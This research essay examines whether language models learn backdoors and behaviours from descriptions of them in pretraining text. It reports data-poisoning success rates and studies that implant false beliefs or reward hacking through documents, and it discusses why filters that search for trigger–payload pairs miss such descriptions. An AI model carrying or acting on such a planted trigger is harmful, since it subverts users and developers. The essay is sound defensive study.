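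Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries works makes the attack look stronger than scoring single tries. The largest agent produced the payload on 50.9% of single tries with the ordinary-text trigger and 1.8% with the rare one. If every prompt with the rare trigger had a 1.8% chance on each try, about 44% of them would have succeeded at least once in 32 tries. Only 10.5% did, so the successes must have clustered on a few prompts.

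The demonstrations used different conversation formats from the one the agents later learned, which may have weakened them. But ordinary prose resembles the agents' format even less, so the mismatch doesn't explain why descriptions did better. The descriptions also came in a wider range of styles, which could explain part of the gap. Hu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that clean post-training overwrites learned response patterns and leaves learned facts intact.

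Fine-tuning on data without poison also made the backdoor appear more often. In the largest model, the ordinary-text trigger succeeded on 30% of prompts after pretraining and on 92% after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning taught the model to hold a conversation and issue commands, so the model had probably learned the link during pretraining but could not reliably act on it.

### Why the study does not separate count from share

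All the models in the main comparison trained on the same amount of text with the same share of poison. When Hu and colleagues lowered the share for the largest model, using descriptions and the rare trigger, the count fell with it:

| Poison share | Poisoned documents | Success in at least one of 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

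The corpus size was fixed, so these runs can't separate the effects of count and share. Each row is a single run, and the small rise at the bottom is probably noise.

The researchers also trained each model on a corpus matched to its size. In three of these runs, each with a single seed, the number of descriptions stayed at 50,000 while the corpus grew from 15 billion to 40 billion to 100 billion tokens. The success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, respectively. Neither the constant number of descriptions nor their shrinking share of the corpus can explain this rise and fall, but the model grew along with the corpus, and one seed per size is too few to interpret the pattern.

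The lowest share tested, 0.00005% (250 descriptions in 100 billion tokens), produced no successes. The lowest share with any success was 0.0005%. Nobody has yet shown whether the constant count found for demonstrations also holds for descriptions.

### Learning to fear a shock from words

People can learn to fear something from a description alone. Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps told participants that they would receive between one and three shocks while looking at a particular face. The participants' bodies then reacted more strongly to that face, although they had received no shocks while looking at it.

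Raes, De Houwer and colleagues (2014), in *Do CS-US Pairings Actually Matter?*, tested whether real pairings add anything to such instructions. They told 32 people that a shock would sometimes follow two of three snowflake patterns. In a practice phase, one of the two patterns was followed by real shocks and the other by a picture of a lightning bolt that represented the shock. The researchers then said that all further shocks would be real, but gave none. Participants expected a shock equally after both patterns and sweated about equally, but at first they reported more fear of the pattern that had come with real shocks.

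Instructions can also reduce fear, but perhaps not for long. *Effects of verbal instructions and physical threat removal prior to extinction training* (Wendt, Hufenbach and colleagues, 2020) found that instructions given before extinction made fear fade faster but hardly affected how much fear returned 24 hours later.

### Propositions or links

Mitchell, De Houwer and Lovibond argue in *The propositional nature of human associative learning* (2009) that people learn relations between events by reasoning. On their view, the learner forms a proposition, such as "the tone causes the shock". A proposition can be true or false and specifies how two things are related, whereas an associative link only makes the thought of one bring up the other. People can form propositions from experience or from instruction, so this view needs no separate explanation for instructed fear, in which a person fears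 the tone after only being told that a shock follows it.

The theory also treats blocking as an inference. If a noise already leads to a shock and adding a light doesn't make the shock stronger, a person can conclude that the light does nothing. This reasoning works only if two causes together would produce a larger effect than one. Mitchell and Lovibond reported in 2002 that people show blocking only when they make this assumption. The Rescorla–Wagner rule doesn't include such beliefs.

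One of the three main replies from defenders of associative theories is that words can create links too. Hearing "the tone means a shock" brings the tone and the shock to mind together, which might be enough to link them. Raes and colleagues point out that this makes associative theories and their rivals hard to tell apart, because either can be adapted to predict that real pairings add to the effect of instructions or that they don't.

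Another reply is that people have two learning systems, and only one responds to instructions. A brain-imaging study, *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex*, found that activity in the striatum and orbitofrontal cortex changed when researchers told participants which cue now predicted a shock. Activity in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, followed only the shocks. Pierre Perruchet found a similar split in behaviour in 1985. He played people a tone that was followed by a puff of air to the eye on half the trials. After several puffs in a row, they expected another puff less but blinked more at the tone.

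In *Link-based learning theory creates more problems than it solves*, Mitchell, De Houwer and Lovibond reply to their critics that the evidence favours a single propositional process, and they challenge supporters of two systems to specify them well enough to test. Some later results fit the propositional view. In *Rapid Top-Down Control of Behavior Due to Propositional Knowledge*, a simple instruction overrode trained responses even when people had only about a quarter of a second. *Safe From Harm* found that people avoided a threat equally whether they had learned of it through experience, instruction or inference.

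Of the commentaries on the original article, *A one-system theory that is not propositional* (2009) is the most relevant to networks. It argues that reasoning with propositions needs some underlying machinery, which a system of links could plausibly provide. It is an open question whether a language model's weights come to represent a stated rule or only which words tend to go together.

### Models that act on what they have read

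Language models can act on a described behaviour without seeing an example of it. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment by Lukas Berglund and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on descriptions of fictional chatbots, including one called Pangolin that speaks German. When the researchers prompted the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German.

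Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how deeply models absorb such claims in *Believe It or Not*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that all supported one false fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. After training on documents in which bakers set their ovens to 450°F for cakes, instead of the usual 350°F, the model used the false temperature in practical tasks such as writing code for an oven. Across 24 false facts, the models usually kept the new belief when told to question it, except when the fact plainly contradicted basic knowledge.

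These beliefs typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Less plausible facts needed more documents, as an error-correction rule would predict, because the model starts with a lower probability for them. With the total fixed at 40,000, increasing the variety of documents barely changed the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the fact in less direct ways. Variety could matter similarly for a described backdoor, because the model has to apply what it read when it acts as an agent.

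The content of a description also matters. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote two sets of documents, one describing Claude, Anthropic's language model, as often reward hacking and the other describing it as never doing so. Reward hacking means earning a high score while violating the intent of a request. Neither set contained examples, and both used the relevant keywords about equally often. In one of the larger models, training on the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and training on the second lowered it to 3.5%.

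If only the pairing of "Claude" with "reward hacking" mattered, both sets should have raised the rate. The model's written reasoning showed some sign of such an effect, with talk of seeking reward rising from 0.5% to 7.3% after the first set and to 2.2% after the second. The effects on behaviour were much weaker after realistic post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in models with 6.9 billion parameters. Adding documents about well-behaved AI to pretraining cut misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, and a smaller effect remained after post-training.

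Descriptions can also make later examples more effective. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o learned a fictional chatbot's behaviour more readily from examples after training on facts about that chatbot, though not for every behaviour. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of the related ability to infer which chatbot had produced an example. A model trained on descriptions of a backdoor might likewise need fewer demonstrations to learn it, but these experiments did not test that.

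### Does text prediction still pair the trigger and payload?

A defender of the pairing account can reply that a description is itself a conditioning trial. If a document mentions the trigger and then the payload, next-token training raises the probability of the payload's text after the trigger. The descriptions Hu and colleagues used included the command itself, so the model could have learned this pairing directly.

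Pangolin is harder to explain this way, because the name was followed by a description of German rather than by German text. This could be second-order conditioning. Once a dog salivates at a tone, pairing a light with the tone can make the dog salivate at the light, even though food has never followed the light. Likewise, a model might link "Pangolin" to the word "German", which ordinary pretraining has already linked to speaking German.

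To account for all these results, conditioning theory would still have to explain why a pairing in prose transfers to an agent's actions better than a pairing in conversation does. It would also have to explain how learning depends on the stated relation between two things, because a link between "lighthouse" and "rhyme" is the same whether a document affirms or denies the rule.

An experiment on the sailing club's model could distinguish between the accounts. Each version of the model would train on the same number of documents, with the words for the trigger and payload the same distance apart. Only the claim or the order of the words would differ between versions.

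| Claim in the documents | Prediction if the model learns only pairings | Prediction if the model learns the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Requests about lighthouses make the club's model rhyme | Backdoor | Backdoor |
| Requests about lighthouses never make the club's model rhyme | Backdoor | No backdoor |
| Requests about lighthouses make a rowing club's model rhyme | Backdoor | No backdoor |
| The club's model rhymes if a request mentions a lighthouse | Weak or no backdoor | Backdoor |

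The second row is harder to interpret because language models often mishandle negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37% to 71% of cases, such as naming Madrid as a city that is not Spain's capital. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) traces such errors to a shortcut that promotes the associated answer and overrides a mechanism that handles the negation correctly. A backdoor learned from denials might therefore reflect this weakness rather than an inability to learn rules. To check for this, the researchers should also put the denials in a prompt and test whether the model answers questions about them correctly.

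Word order is also an imperfect test. A model trained on a fact in one direction often can't retrieve it in the other, which is known as the reversal curse. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found signs that models store the two directions as separate entries even when training lets them retrieve both. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the failure mainly to the order of the training text rather than a failure to understand the relation. A model might therefore fail in the last row even if it had learned the rule.

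The rowing-club documents are the cleanest test because they involve neither negation nor a change of order. The model would still have to know which club it belongs to, so every version should receive the same separate documents about its identity. The results of Hu, Wright and colleagues suggest that the backdoor could be strong when the documents are about the right model and weaker when they are about another.

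### What filters for pairings miss

A defender who searches training data for examples of a backdoor will miss descriptions of it. In the club's case, the prankster's newsletters contain no rhyming reports, so a search for trigger–payload examples would find none there.

Searching for documents that contain both the trigger and the payload would catch descriptions like those Hu and colleagues used, but only if the defender already knew what to look for. This search would still miss a payload described in other words, as with Pangolin's German. A broader filter could flag any document that makes claims about how an AI model behaves, but it would also flag much ordinary writing about AI, including the kind that made Tice and colleagues' models behave better.

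The thresholds measured for demonstrations are also a poor guide to how many descriptions are dangerous. Descriptions often seem to require more documents than simple demonstrated payloads do. Slocum and colleagues usually needed thousands, and Hu and colleagues never succeeded with 250. But those studies used different models and harder tests, so a defender can't treat a few hundred descriptions as safe.

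A developer might respond by adding documents that deny the rule or describe the model as ignoring strange triggers. The experiments on reward hacking show that such documents can shift behaviour in the right direction, but nobody has tried them against a planted backdoor. Fear returned in the experiment by Wendt and colleagues, which is a reason to test whether the backdoor returns too.

Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run. This works the same way whether the model learned the backdoor from examples or from descriptions, but it helps much less against a payload such as a subtly false answer, which is harder to detect than a dangerous command.
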